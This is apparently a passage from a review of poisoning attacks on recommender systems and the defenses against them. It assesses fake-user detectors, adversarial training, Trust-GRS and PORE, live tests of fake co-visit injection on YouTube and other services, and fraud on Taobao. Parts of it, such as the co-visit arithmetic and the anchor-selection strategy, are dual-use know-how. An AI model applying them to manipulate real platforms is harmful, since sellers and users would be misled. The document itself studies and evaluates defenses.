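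This worked very well against the random attack. At an attack size of 5%, the detector missed 0.2% of the fake users and flagged almost no real ones, and the hit ratio ended up slightly below its level before the attack. Against the NeuMF attack, it missed about 30% of the fake users on average:

| Attack size | Fake users | Fake users missed | Real users removed | HR@10 after filtering | People gained |
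|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 119 | 0.0030 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 3 | 120 | 0.0029 | Less than 1 |
| 3% | 28 | 7 | 121 | 0.0045 | 2 |
| 5% | 47 | 11 | 122 | 0.0067 | 4 |

Without a detector, the 47 fake users gained about 12 people, so a third of the effect remained under detection. At attack sizes of 1% or less, almost no effect remained, and the attack did no better than random fillers. Huang and colleagues conclude that their attack "is still effective" under detection, but this is true only of the larger attack sizes.

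However, to remove 36 fake users with the detector, the platform also had to discard the ratings of 122 real ones, or 13% of its users. The detector counted top ratings to protect real users, but this lowered the share of real users flagged only from 14.1% to 12.9%. More than 130 real users were under suspicion, so many popular films probably had more than four top ratings and looked like targets.

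The detector discarded some real fans of the target film. Huang and colleagues think this helps explain the low hit ratios at small attack sizes. They did not run the detector on clean data, so we can't tell how much of the drop in hit ratio comes from removing fake users and how much from removing fans.

The classifier also had training data that a platform would rarely have. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack, using 300 labeled fake users from that attack, more than six times as many as the largest attack contained. The method also works only on star ratings. On the Last.fm data, which has no rating values, all five statistics are zero. It would therefore be useless for the many deep-learning recommenders that train on clicks.

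### RecAD's six detectors

In RecAD, Wang and colleagues tested six detectors against five attacks, including RevAdv and Leg-UP. Three of the detectors learn from labeled fake users, SemiSAD needs only a few labels, and PCASelectUser and FAP need none.

The detectors did not all face the same mixture of users. Their published error rates imply the proportions in the last column:

| Detector | Fake users caught | Real users wrongly flagged | Fake users per 100 real ones |
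|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector (labels) | 90–91% | 5–6% | 60–65 |
| CoDetector (labels) | 84–86% | 12–14% | 60–70 |
| DegreeSAD (labels) | 63% | 16% | About 63 |
| SemiSAD (a few labels) | 0% | 0% | 9–12 |
| PCASelectUser (no labels) | 0–6% | 1–2% | About 5 |
| FAP (no labels), on RevAdv, Leg-UP and the plain GAN | 18–34% | Under 1% | About 5 for RevAdv |

The table leaves out FAP's results on the random and segment attacks because the published figures contradict one another.

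About 91% of the accounts BayesDetector flagged in this test were fake, but more than a third of all the accounts in the test were fake. With the same error rates on a platform with 1,000 real users and ten fake ones, it would catch nine of the fake users and wrongly flag about 55 real ones, so only one flagged account in seven would be fake. The platform could still use such a list to decide which accounts to investigate, but deleting everyone on it would be hard to justify.

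SemiSAD labeled every account as real. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of fake users available for training, a problem real platforms would share.

### When filtering helps the attacker

Wang and colleagues also retrained the recommender on MovieLens-1M after filtering with PCASelectUser. The bandwagon attack and Leg-UP became much weaker. But with the average attack and the plain GAN, the target item ranked higher after filtering than before.

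They suggest that these fake users were indistinguishable from real ones, or that the detector did not allow for the way the attacks create them. Either could explain why filtering failed to help, but neither explains why it made things worse. PCASelectUser removed perhaps 17 of the GAN's 300 or so fake users and more than 80 real ones. Those real users may have supported items that competed with the target. The worse result could also be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

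PCASelectUser had identical error rates on Leg-UP and the plain GAN, yet the target fell in one case and rose in the other. Detection accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a defense works. It counts all missed accounts equally, although some fake users influence the model more than others, and it ignores the effect of removing real users. The hit ratio alone can also mislead, because a platform could reduce it to zero by deleting all the users who like the target. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring both. A platform would also want to know how well the filtered system recommends other items.

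RecAD's experiment provides little evidence of how attacks would fare against a good detector, because PCASelectUser misses at least 94% of fake users. Wang and colleagues don't report hit ratios after filtering with BayesDetector, which would have been a much more demanding test.

### Adversarial training

A platform can also leave the fake users in the data and make the model less sensitive to them. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training loss L(θ) with:

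L(θ) + λ · L(θ + Δ)

Here Δ is the small shift in the user and item vectors that raises the loss most, and λ sets the weight given to the shifted model's loss. The trained model must therefore still fit the data when its vectors move slightly in the worst direction. SharpAP uses nearly the same calculation to make attacks stronger.

APR (adversarial personalized ranking) allows the same size of shift for every user. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that this is wasteful because most users never see the target item even when an attack succeeds. On the Gowalla check-in data, the users whose histories the model fitted best were the most likely to see it. Their method, VAT (vulnerability-aware adversarial training), is meant to apply larger shifts to these users and smaller ones to everyone else.

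The published formula seems to do the opposite. It multiplies the maximum shift by σ(1/x), where σ maps numbers to the range 0 to 1 and x is the relative difference between the user's loss and the average loss. A user with half the average loss, whom the model fits well, gets a factor of 0.12, while a user with 1.5 times the average loss gets 0.88. This may be a misprint, but anyone reproducing the results would have to check the code.

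The table shows how many real users saw the target when the victim model was LightGCN. Almost none saw it before the attacks. GraphRfi is a fraud detector built into a recommender. StDenoise tries to remove misleading interactions by checking how similar the user's and item's vectors are.

| Dataset and attack | No defense | GraphRfi | StDenoise | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 70 | 30 | 35 | 27 | 27 |
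| Gowalla, bandwagon | 191 | 212 | 100 | 99 | 77 |
| Gowalla, NeuMF attack | 69 | 68 | 175 | 57 | 42 |
| Gowalla, RevAdv | 214 | 168 | 389 | 196 | 136 |
| Yelp, random | 121 | 137 | 18 | 92 | 26 |
| Yelp, bandwagon | 407 | 303 | 510 | 333 | 220 |
| Yelp, NeuMF attack | 143 | 184 | 1,247 | 117 | 116 |
| Yelp, RevAdv | 558 | 506 | 1,889 | 361 | 294 |

VAT reduced the effect of every attack. Across all 22 tests, which also cover matrix factorization and a news dataset, it removed half of the attack's effect on average, and between about 16% and 91% in individual tests. The 21.53% reduction reported in the paper's introduction matches VAT's average lead over the best competing defense, so it understates the improvement over an undefended system.

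VAT also does not seem to reduce accuracy. On clean Gowalla data, it raised the share of held-out check-ins that matrix factorization placed in users' top 20 from 11.4% to 13.4%. APR reached 13.1%, so most of this improvement comes from adversarial training in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training corrects overfitting. If so, a better-tuned model might gain less from it.

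On Yelp, StDenoise was the best defense against the random attack, but it made the NeuMF attack almost nine times as effective. Someone who tested it only against the random attack would have recommended it without learning that it can strengthen a better-designed attack.

### Using the training loss to find fake users

In *Trust-GRS*, a 2025 paper on defending graph recommenders, Mu, Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for StDenoise's failure. They trained LightGCN on data poisoned by nine attacks, and in every case the loss fell faster on fake users than on real ones. The model apparently learns fake histories easily because they resemble one another. A method that removes interactions the model fits poorly would therefore mostly remove real ones.

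Mu and colleagues use this difference to find the fake users without labels. Simply deleting the users with the lowest loss after five rounds of training didn't work well. Some fake users remained, the targets still appeared in recommendations, and accuracy fell by as much as 41%. Trust-GRS uses these users as clues instead:

1. Train for five rounds and select the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss.
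2. Give each item a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based on how many of these users chose it.
3. Give every user in the dataset the average suspicion score of their items.
4. Train the recommender again, reducing the influence of suspicious users and items on their neighbors in the graph.

With 5% fake users and five unpopular targets, Trust-GRS reduced HR@50 to zero for all 12 attacks on all three datasets. For LightGCN this was a small reduction, because the undefended hit ratio was usually about 0.002, or 12 users on MovieLens-1M.

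The tests on contrastive models are more demanding. The next table gives HR@50 for SimGCL under CLeaR, an attack designed for contrastive models. AntiFU is a defense trained on examples of known attacks.

| Dataset | No defense | DegreeSAD | AntiFU | Trust-GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.00007 | 0 |
| DouBan | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0 |
| Epinions | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0 |

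AntiFU removed almost all of the attack's effect on MovieLens-1M but almost none on the other two datasets, even though the attack and victim model were the same. Trust-GRS removed the effect on all three datasets.

The defense's success depends on the threshold above which an item counts as a target. On MovieLens-1M, a threshold of 0.6 stopped all the attacks that Mu and colleagues tried, but at 0.8 CLeaR kept about a third of its effect on LightGCN. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also suppresses more real items. In the worst case, recommendation accuracy fell by 31%. A platform would have to choose the threshold without knowing which attack it faces, if any.

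The suspicion scores also create a problem on clean data. Trust-GRS rescales them so that the most suspicious item always gets a score of 1. Even without an attack, at least one item would therefore be wrongly counted as a target. Mu and colleagues report that Trust-GRS hardly affects overall accuracy on clean data, but an average over thousands of items could easily hide the suppression of a few.

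A hit ratio of zero is also the correct outcome only because the targets had a hit ratio of zero before the attack. If fake accounts promoted a film with many real fans, a good defense would return the film's hit ratio to its level before the attack. These experiments can't show whether a defense would do that or remove the film from everyone's recommendations.

### What PORE guarantees

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *PORE* to end what they call the "cat-and-mouse game" between attacks and defenses. PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of s users. Each recommender votes for one item per user in its sample, and PORE recommends each user the N items with the most votes. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none, so the fake users can't affect the votes from those samples.

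Under the guarantee, at least r of the N items a user would normally see stay on the list after an attacker adds e fake users. This holds even if each fake user rates every item and the attacker knows all the data and the whole model, although the attacker's knowledge matters a great deal in the experimental results. Because r is calculated from random samples, there is a chance, at most 0.1% in the experiments, that it is too high for some user.

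The number of fake users that PORE can cover follows from the theorem. With n real users, the theorem allows for a disturbance of:

σ = [s/(n + e)] · [C(n + e, s)/C(n, s)] − s/n

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b users from a. No item can get votes from more than s/n of the small recommenders, because each recommends items only to users in its own sample. For lists of ten, the theorem therefore cannot protect any item unless σ is less than 10·s/n.

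In the main MovieLens-100K experiments, with s = 200, this condition holds for up to ten fake users, an attack size of about 1%. On MovieLens-1M, with s = 500, it holds for up to 27, an attack size of 0.45%. These are upper limits that assume all the small recommenders agree about a user's best item. In practice they disagree, so the guarantee covers fewer fake users. Using smaller samples would raise that number but make the recommendations less accurate.

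Little accuracy was lost when there was no attack. On MovieLens-1M, the share of recommended items that users had rated fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with an item-based recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with BPR. These tests used larger samples than the main experiments, for which the theorem allows at most 13 fake users, but Jia and colleagues report that sample size made little difference to accuracy on clean data. The greater drawback is computation, since the main experiments required training 100,000 small recommenders for each dataset.

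PORE doesn't limit promotion attacks, which are the subject of nearly all the other experiments. With the main settings on MovieLens-100K, the theorem can protect at most eight of a user's ten recommended items, even against a single fake user. The target item could still take one of the remaining places on every user's list. Jia and colleagues say that PORE covers only attacks meant to reduce overall recommendation quality, and they leave to future work a limit on how many users see a promoted item.

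### Attackers who know about the defense, and evidence that platforms keep private

The attacks in the filtering and robust-training experiments were not adapted to the defenses they were tested against. This can overstate a defense's strength, just as testing an attack on its own surrogate can overstate the attack's. Trust-GRS, for example, depends on a difference in training loss that none of the 12 attacks was designed to control, and Mu and colleagues mention attacks that reduce such differences only as future work. Their results are a reasonable estimate of the defense's strength against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but not against one who does.

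Even an attacker who ignores the defense could use a stronger attack. In the MovieLens-1M tests of Xie and colleagues, SharpAP tripled RevAdv's gain on LightGCN to 135 people. If VAT halved that gain, about 68 people would remain, more than the 45 RevAdv alone reached with no defense. This comparison is rough because nobody has shown that VAT would work equally well against SharpAP.

Labels are another weakness, because the fake accounts a platform has caught and can label may differ from the ones it missed. Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors may fail when a real attack doesn't match the examples or assumptions they were built on, and AntiFU's results show how large that failure can be.

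Real platforms, however, have evidence that these experiments leave out. Huang and colleagues note that other detectors use registration details and social connections, which they did not have. Wang and colleagues mention that platforms tie accounts to email addresses and phones. The interaction tables in these tests contain no device identifiers, internet addresses, payment records or account ages. Some public datasets include a little more, such as the joining dates in Yelp's data, but the experiments keep only users, items and ratings or clicks.

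Device and payment records could matter more than any pattern in the ratings. If 47 new accounts share three devices and have never paid for anything, a platform may not need to examine their ratings to detect them. A low detection rate on MovieLens therefore doesn't mean a company would miss the same accounts. Researchers can't measure the difference by adding invented device or payment records to a public dataset, because the result would depend on how they invented them.

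## Tests and observations on live platforms

In offline experiments, researchers play both the attacker and the platform. A few teams have instead tried to change what real services recommend. Most of their tests are old, and none used gradient attacks such as RevAdv. Platform staff and journalists have also described fraud in real shops.

### Changing one person's history

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) tested YouTube, Amazon and Google search by adding false activity to individual users' histories. When someone visited the attacker's web page, their browser silently sent requests to the service, which recorded them as that person's own views or searches. The attack aimed to change one person's recommendations rather than the model that serves everyone, so it is not a poisoning attack in the usual sense, but it shows how live recommenders responded to false clicks.

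On YouTube, the researchers tried to promote 25 videos from each of 100 popular channels, using new accounts with no history. They then opened 114 other videos, and for all 100 channels, target videos appeared in the suggestions beside every one of the 114. These lists had 20 to 40 entries, of which at most two depended on the user's history, and the targets took both.

The attack worked less well on people with real histories. Of 22 volunteers who had already watched many videos, 14 (64%) saw a target beside each of three videos they chose, compared with 100% in the test without real histories. The choice of targets may explain part of the difference, since the volunteers' test used a single, moderately popular channel. Longer histories generally gave more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 past views was still shown a target nearly 80% of the time.

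One YouTube test did change the shared data. The researchers uploaded two videos and asked volunteers to watch them one after the other. YouTube linked the videos even though each received fewer than 70 views. For new accounts with the first video in their history, the second was the top suggestion beside 80 of the 114 test videos. It never appeared for new accounts without that history. Xing and colleagues found sellers offering 40,000 views for $15 at the time.

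On Amazon, the team tried to promote the 100 bestselling products in each of 32 categories, and about 78% appeared on a new visitor's home page. Only 5% of gift cards did, partly because Amazon recommended its own. Less popular products were harder to promote, probably because few other products had links to them. On Google, false searches moved 28% of 1,290 pages from the second or third page of results to the first, but the effect lasted at most four searches or ten minutes.

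All these effects occurred on the live services. To limit harm, the researchers kept the tests small and used their own and volunteers' accounts.

### Fake co-visits on five services

The closest live test to a gray-box poisoning attack is by Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. They attacked lists of the "people who viewed this also viewed" kind. A co-visit occurs when someone views two items in the same session, and the recommender scores a pair of items like this:

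similarity = co-visits of the two items / f(views of the first, views of the second)

In YouTube's published version, f multiplies the two view counts. Amazon's version takes the square root of that product, which gives cosine similarity.

Suppose an attacker wants a target video to appear beside another video, the anchor. The last video on the anchor's recommendation list has 10,000 views and 200 co-visits with the anchor. The anchor's views affect all its candidates equally, so we can leave them out and score this last video at 200/10,000, or 0.02. A target with 1,000 views and no co-visits needs 21 fake ones to beat it, because 21/1,021 is just over 0.02. A target with 100,000 views would need 2,041. The formula favors videos with few views, so YouTube excluded those below a minimum view count.

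The attacker has a limited number of fake co-visits and must decide which anchors to use and how many co-visits to assign to each. Yang and colleagues state this as an optimization problem whose goal is to show the target to as many people as possible. On YouTube, their attacker could see the recommendation lists and view counts but had to estimate co-visit counts. On eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, the attacker could see only the lists. The attacker therefore had partial data and a guess about the algorithm, which would be gray-box under most definitions.

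Using one server, the team spent about a week estimating the missing numbers and three weeks attacking. Every 12 hours, their program checked the lists and replaced anchors that weren't responding. Attackers in most offline experiments get no such feedback.

On YouTube, the program made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours. On average, each of the 20 promoted videos reached the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos, over half of those tried. These anchors had more than 600,000 combined views per promoted video, but those were past views, and nobody measured how many people later saw the promoted videos. Each anchor had only 500 to 10,000 views, and an old video with so few may get few new viewers.

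The attacks had smaller effects on the other services. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared on the lists of more than 20 others, and a promoted person on LinkedIn rose about 15 places on other people's lists. A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay than on YouTube. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden view counts, but eBay also gave much more weight to registered users, and the team had only ten accounts there. For Amazon, they left out products whose lists changed type during the test, so the published success rate covers only the cases that were easy to follow.

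Only the simulations compared the optimized attack with simpler ones. It beat attacks that used random or popular anchors, and it was stronger when the attacker knew more. Showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 cut the attack's effect by about 40%, which suggests that a platform can weaken this attack by publishing less information. The tests on live services did not include the same comparison, so they show that fake visits changed the lists but not how much the optimization contributed.

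The tests also affected real people. On each service, Yang and colleagues tried to promote 20 items and to push 20 others, which on Yelp were real restaurants, off recommendation lists. They knew of no way to get these results without affecting the live systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that the study was exempt from ethics-board review.

### A later test with weaker results

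Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, tried fake co-visits again on YouTube and Yelp. They also tested Taobao (Alibaba's online marketplace) and 360 App Market (a Chinese app store). For each pair of items, they visited both repeatedly, usually for a week, to get one item, the target, onto the other's recommendation list. They checked whether anonymous visits changed the list for everyone. For visits from logged-in accounts, they checked only those accounts' lists.

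| Service | Pairs in each test | Successes for all visitors | Successes for the logged-in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 100 | 7 | 68 (average of nine accounts) |
| 360 App Market | 50 | 41 | 44 |
| Taobao | 50 | 15 | 22 |
| Yelp | 50 | 0 | 2 |

A seller who wants new customers needs changes that all visitors see. Such changes were common on the app store, rare on YouTube and absent on Yelp, so even a simple attack can do very well on one service and fail on another.

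The success rate on YouTube was 7%, compared with over half in the 2017 study, but the tests differ too much to show that YouTube had become safer. In the later test, the 100 anchor videos averaged 2.4 million views, while the seven on which the attack worked averaged 75,700. The earlier team had avoided popular anchors and replaced the ones that failed. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that YouTube detected some of the fake visits.

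In another YouTube test, the researchers used nine accounts to like and comment on both videos of each pair. This changed the recommendation list for everyone in 15 of 100 cases, about twice the seven achieved by a week of anonymous viewing. The study reports no results for pairs they left alone, and lists also change by themselves, so chance may account for some of the successes in both tests.

None of the 50 targets appeared on Taobao's home page after the team added related products to a user's history. The researchers did not try fake reviews on Yelp because the reviews could have misled real customers. For the tests on personal histories, they used only accounts they had created.

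### Learning from live lists and attacking a local model

Recommendation lists can also help an attacker who has neither the interaction data nor the algorithm. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) built surrogate models from the lists that live services showed them. On Amazon, Airbnb and NetEase Music, a Chinese streaming service, they followed recommendations from item to item. On MovieLens, they rated films and recorded what the site suggested next. The surrogate gives each item a vector of 128 numbers and learns to place two items' vectors close together if the site recommends one item beside the other.

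The researchers then checked how much of each site's top-five list the surrogate could reproduce. The share was 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 81% for NetEase Music, 78% for Amazon books, 75% for a mixture of Amazon products and 71% for the smaller of two MovieLens samples. For lists of 20 on the Amazon mixture, it fell to 50%.

These percentages probably overstate how much the surrogate had learned, because the test items came from the same collection as the training lists. The Manhattan collection had 5,000 listings and the test used 5,000, so the surrogate may largely have been reproducing lists from its training data. That may be enough for an attacker if the collection covers the relevant part of the catalog.

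For ethical reasons, the team ran the attack itself only on local datasets, against nine recommenders they had trained. With 5% fake users on MovieLens-1M, the target items took between 19% and 31% of the places on top-ten lists from four neural models. With the simpler attacks, they took at most 11%. The published formula for this share averages over items' lists instead of users' lists, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the hit ratios in other studies.

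The local attacker also had generous access to the recommender. For each dataset, the attacker trained the surrogate on 100,000 samples of recommendations, although MovieLens-100K has only 1,682 films. On the live sites, the team made at most four requests a minute. At that rate, 100,000 requests would take more than 17 days.

The study therefore tests the two halves of an attack on different systems. It shows that an outsider can imitate some of a live site's recommendation lists, and that fake users designed from such lists can change a local model. It doesn't show how many fake accounts it would take to change the live site, because a list gives the order of the recommendations but not the amount of real activity behind each one. In the co-visit example, two targets could need 21 and 2,041 fake visits to reach the same position.

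### Fraud on Taobao and elsewhere

Real fraudsters try to manipulate recommenders. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, describe an attack they call "Ride Item's Coattails". Fraudsters click on both popular products and a low-quality one, so that the recommender links them and shows the low-quality product to people who like the popular ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), a team that included Alibaba staff, report in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* that this fraud is common on Taobao and that organized groups of crowd workers carry it out.

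This is close to the bandwagon attack, which requires little more than a list of popular products. The strength of simple baseline attacks may therefore matter more to Taobao's current problem than how sophisticated attacks compare with them.

If the fraud is common, sellers presumably believe it pays. Their belief is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because a seller who buys fake clicks can't easily tell which later sales the clicks caused. Both papers set out to detect the fraud, not to measure how many additional shoppers saw or bought the products.

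There is more public evidence about fake sales and reputations. *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015) studied markets where Taobao sellers hired people to make fake purchases. Some sellers could post hundreds of tasks a day. Taobao often ranked search results by the number of items sold, so fake orders could move a product up, according to Caixin Global's *The Fake Engagement Powering China's Internet* (2019). Digital Commerce 360 reported that Alibaba's logistics company had ended a partnership with a courier that helped merchants create fake orders.

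*Online E-Commerce Fraud* (2018) describes a system for detecting fake visits and purchases on Taobao, with a reported accuracy of 98.16%. It targeted merchants trying to rise in search results. Their fake purchases might also affect recommendations if the recommender learns from them, but a higher search rank is not evidence of that.

Official action can also address problems related to recommender poisoning rather than poisoning itself. In June 2019, Shanghai's market regulator summoned executives from Qutoutiao, an app that paid users to engage with content, and from similar companies. Caixin Global reported that the regulator criticized them for poor platform management and illegal advertisements.

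TikTok (2025) called e-commerce fraud "a professionalized industry" whose members include investors, developers and logistics specialists. It recommended watching for sudden increases in listings and sales volume, and for sellers who switch categories. If this description is right, such groups may be able to obtain many accounts more easily than a lone attacker could. But the post describes fraud in general, and people who are good at creating shops or stealing accounts aren't necessarily good at choosing filler items.

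### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured an optimized gray-box attack on a live service known to use a deep-learning recommender. Each lacks at least one part of that test:

| Study | Optimized attack | Effect measured on a live service | Known deep-learning victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, 2013 | No | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019 | No | Yes | No |
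| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes, on local datasets |

YouTube may be a partial exception. Google engineers described a deep recommender for the site in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), so the later tests there may have changed the output of a deep model. But outsiders could not tell which system had produced a given list, and both teams planned their attacks around co-visits.

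The live results are therefore best treated as evidence that attackers can meet one necessary condition, which is getting enough false behavior past a platform's filters to change what it recommends. An attack on a modern deep model could work better or worse. Such a model might use evidence beyond co-visits, such as item content and watch time, which would dilute the fake clicks. But it might also spread their influence to users who never viewed the anchor, which a simple co-visit list cannot do.

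### Why field evidence is scarce

A realistic test would require researchers to deceive a company and alter what its customers see. Fake accounts usually break a platform's terms of use, and depending on the country and the method, the test may also break the law. Promoting one seller's product pushes another seller's product down the recommendations, and that seller has not agreed to the test. Researchers can reduce the harm by promoting their own items and watching only their own accounts, but then they can't measure the effect on ordinary users.

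An attack's effect on the hit ratio is hard for an outsider to observe, because the ratio depends on personal lists that only the platform and each user can see. In the co-visit studies, researchers could check their results because everyone can see the list beside a product or video. Suppose an attack raises the hit ratio from 0.2% to 1.2%, a large gain by the standards of many offline experiments. Among 22 volunteers, an average of 0.22 more people would see the target. To detect the change reliably, researchers would need roughly a thousand people in each of two groups, one that sees the poisoned system and one that doesn't. Those groups are also hard to create, because poisoning changes the model for everyone.

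A platform could avoid most of these problems by adding fake users to a private copy of its logs, running its usual fraud filters, retraining its production model and comparing the recommendations with those from a model trained on the original logs. No customer would see the poisoned recommendations. Companies may already do this, but publishing the results could help attackers and would show sellers how often the defenses fail.

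Public evidence is biased toward attacks that worked, because researchers have more reason to write those up than attacks that YouTube or Yelp stopped, although Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did publish their failures. Companies often fix a weakness after researchers report it, so a published success may describe a service that has since changed.

Successful fraud, in contrast, may never come to light, because the seller has no reason to reveal it and the platform may not notice. Digital Commerce 360 reported that 2.2% of about 4,000 Taobao merchants in one study suddenly disappeared, apparently because Alibaba had closed their shops for fraud. Alibaba declined to comment. If the remaining merchants had also bought fake orders, Alibaba may have missed the orders, punished the merchants less visibly, or removed the orders without closing the shops. An outsider sees an open shop in each case,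 even though the fraud worked if Alibaba missed the orders and may have achieved nothing if it removed them.
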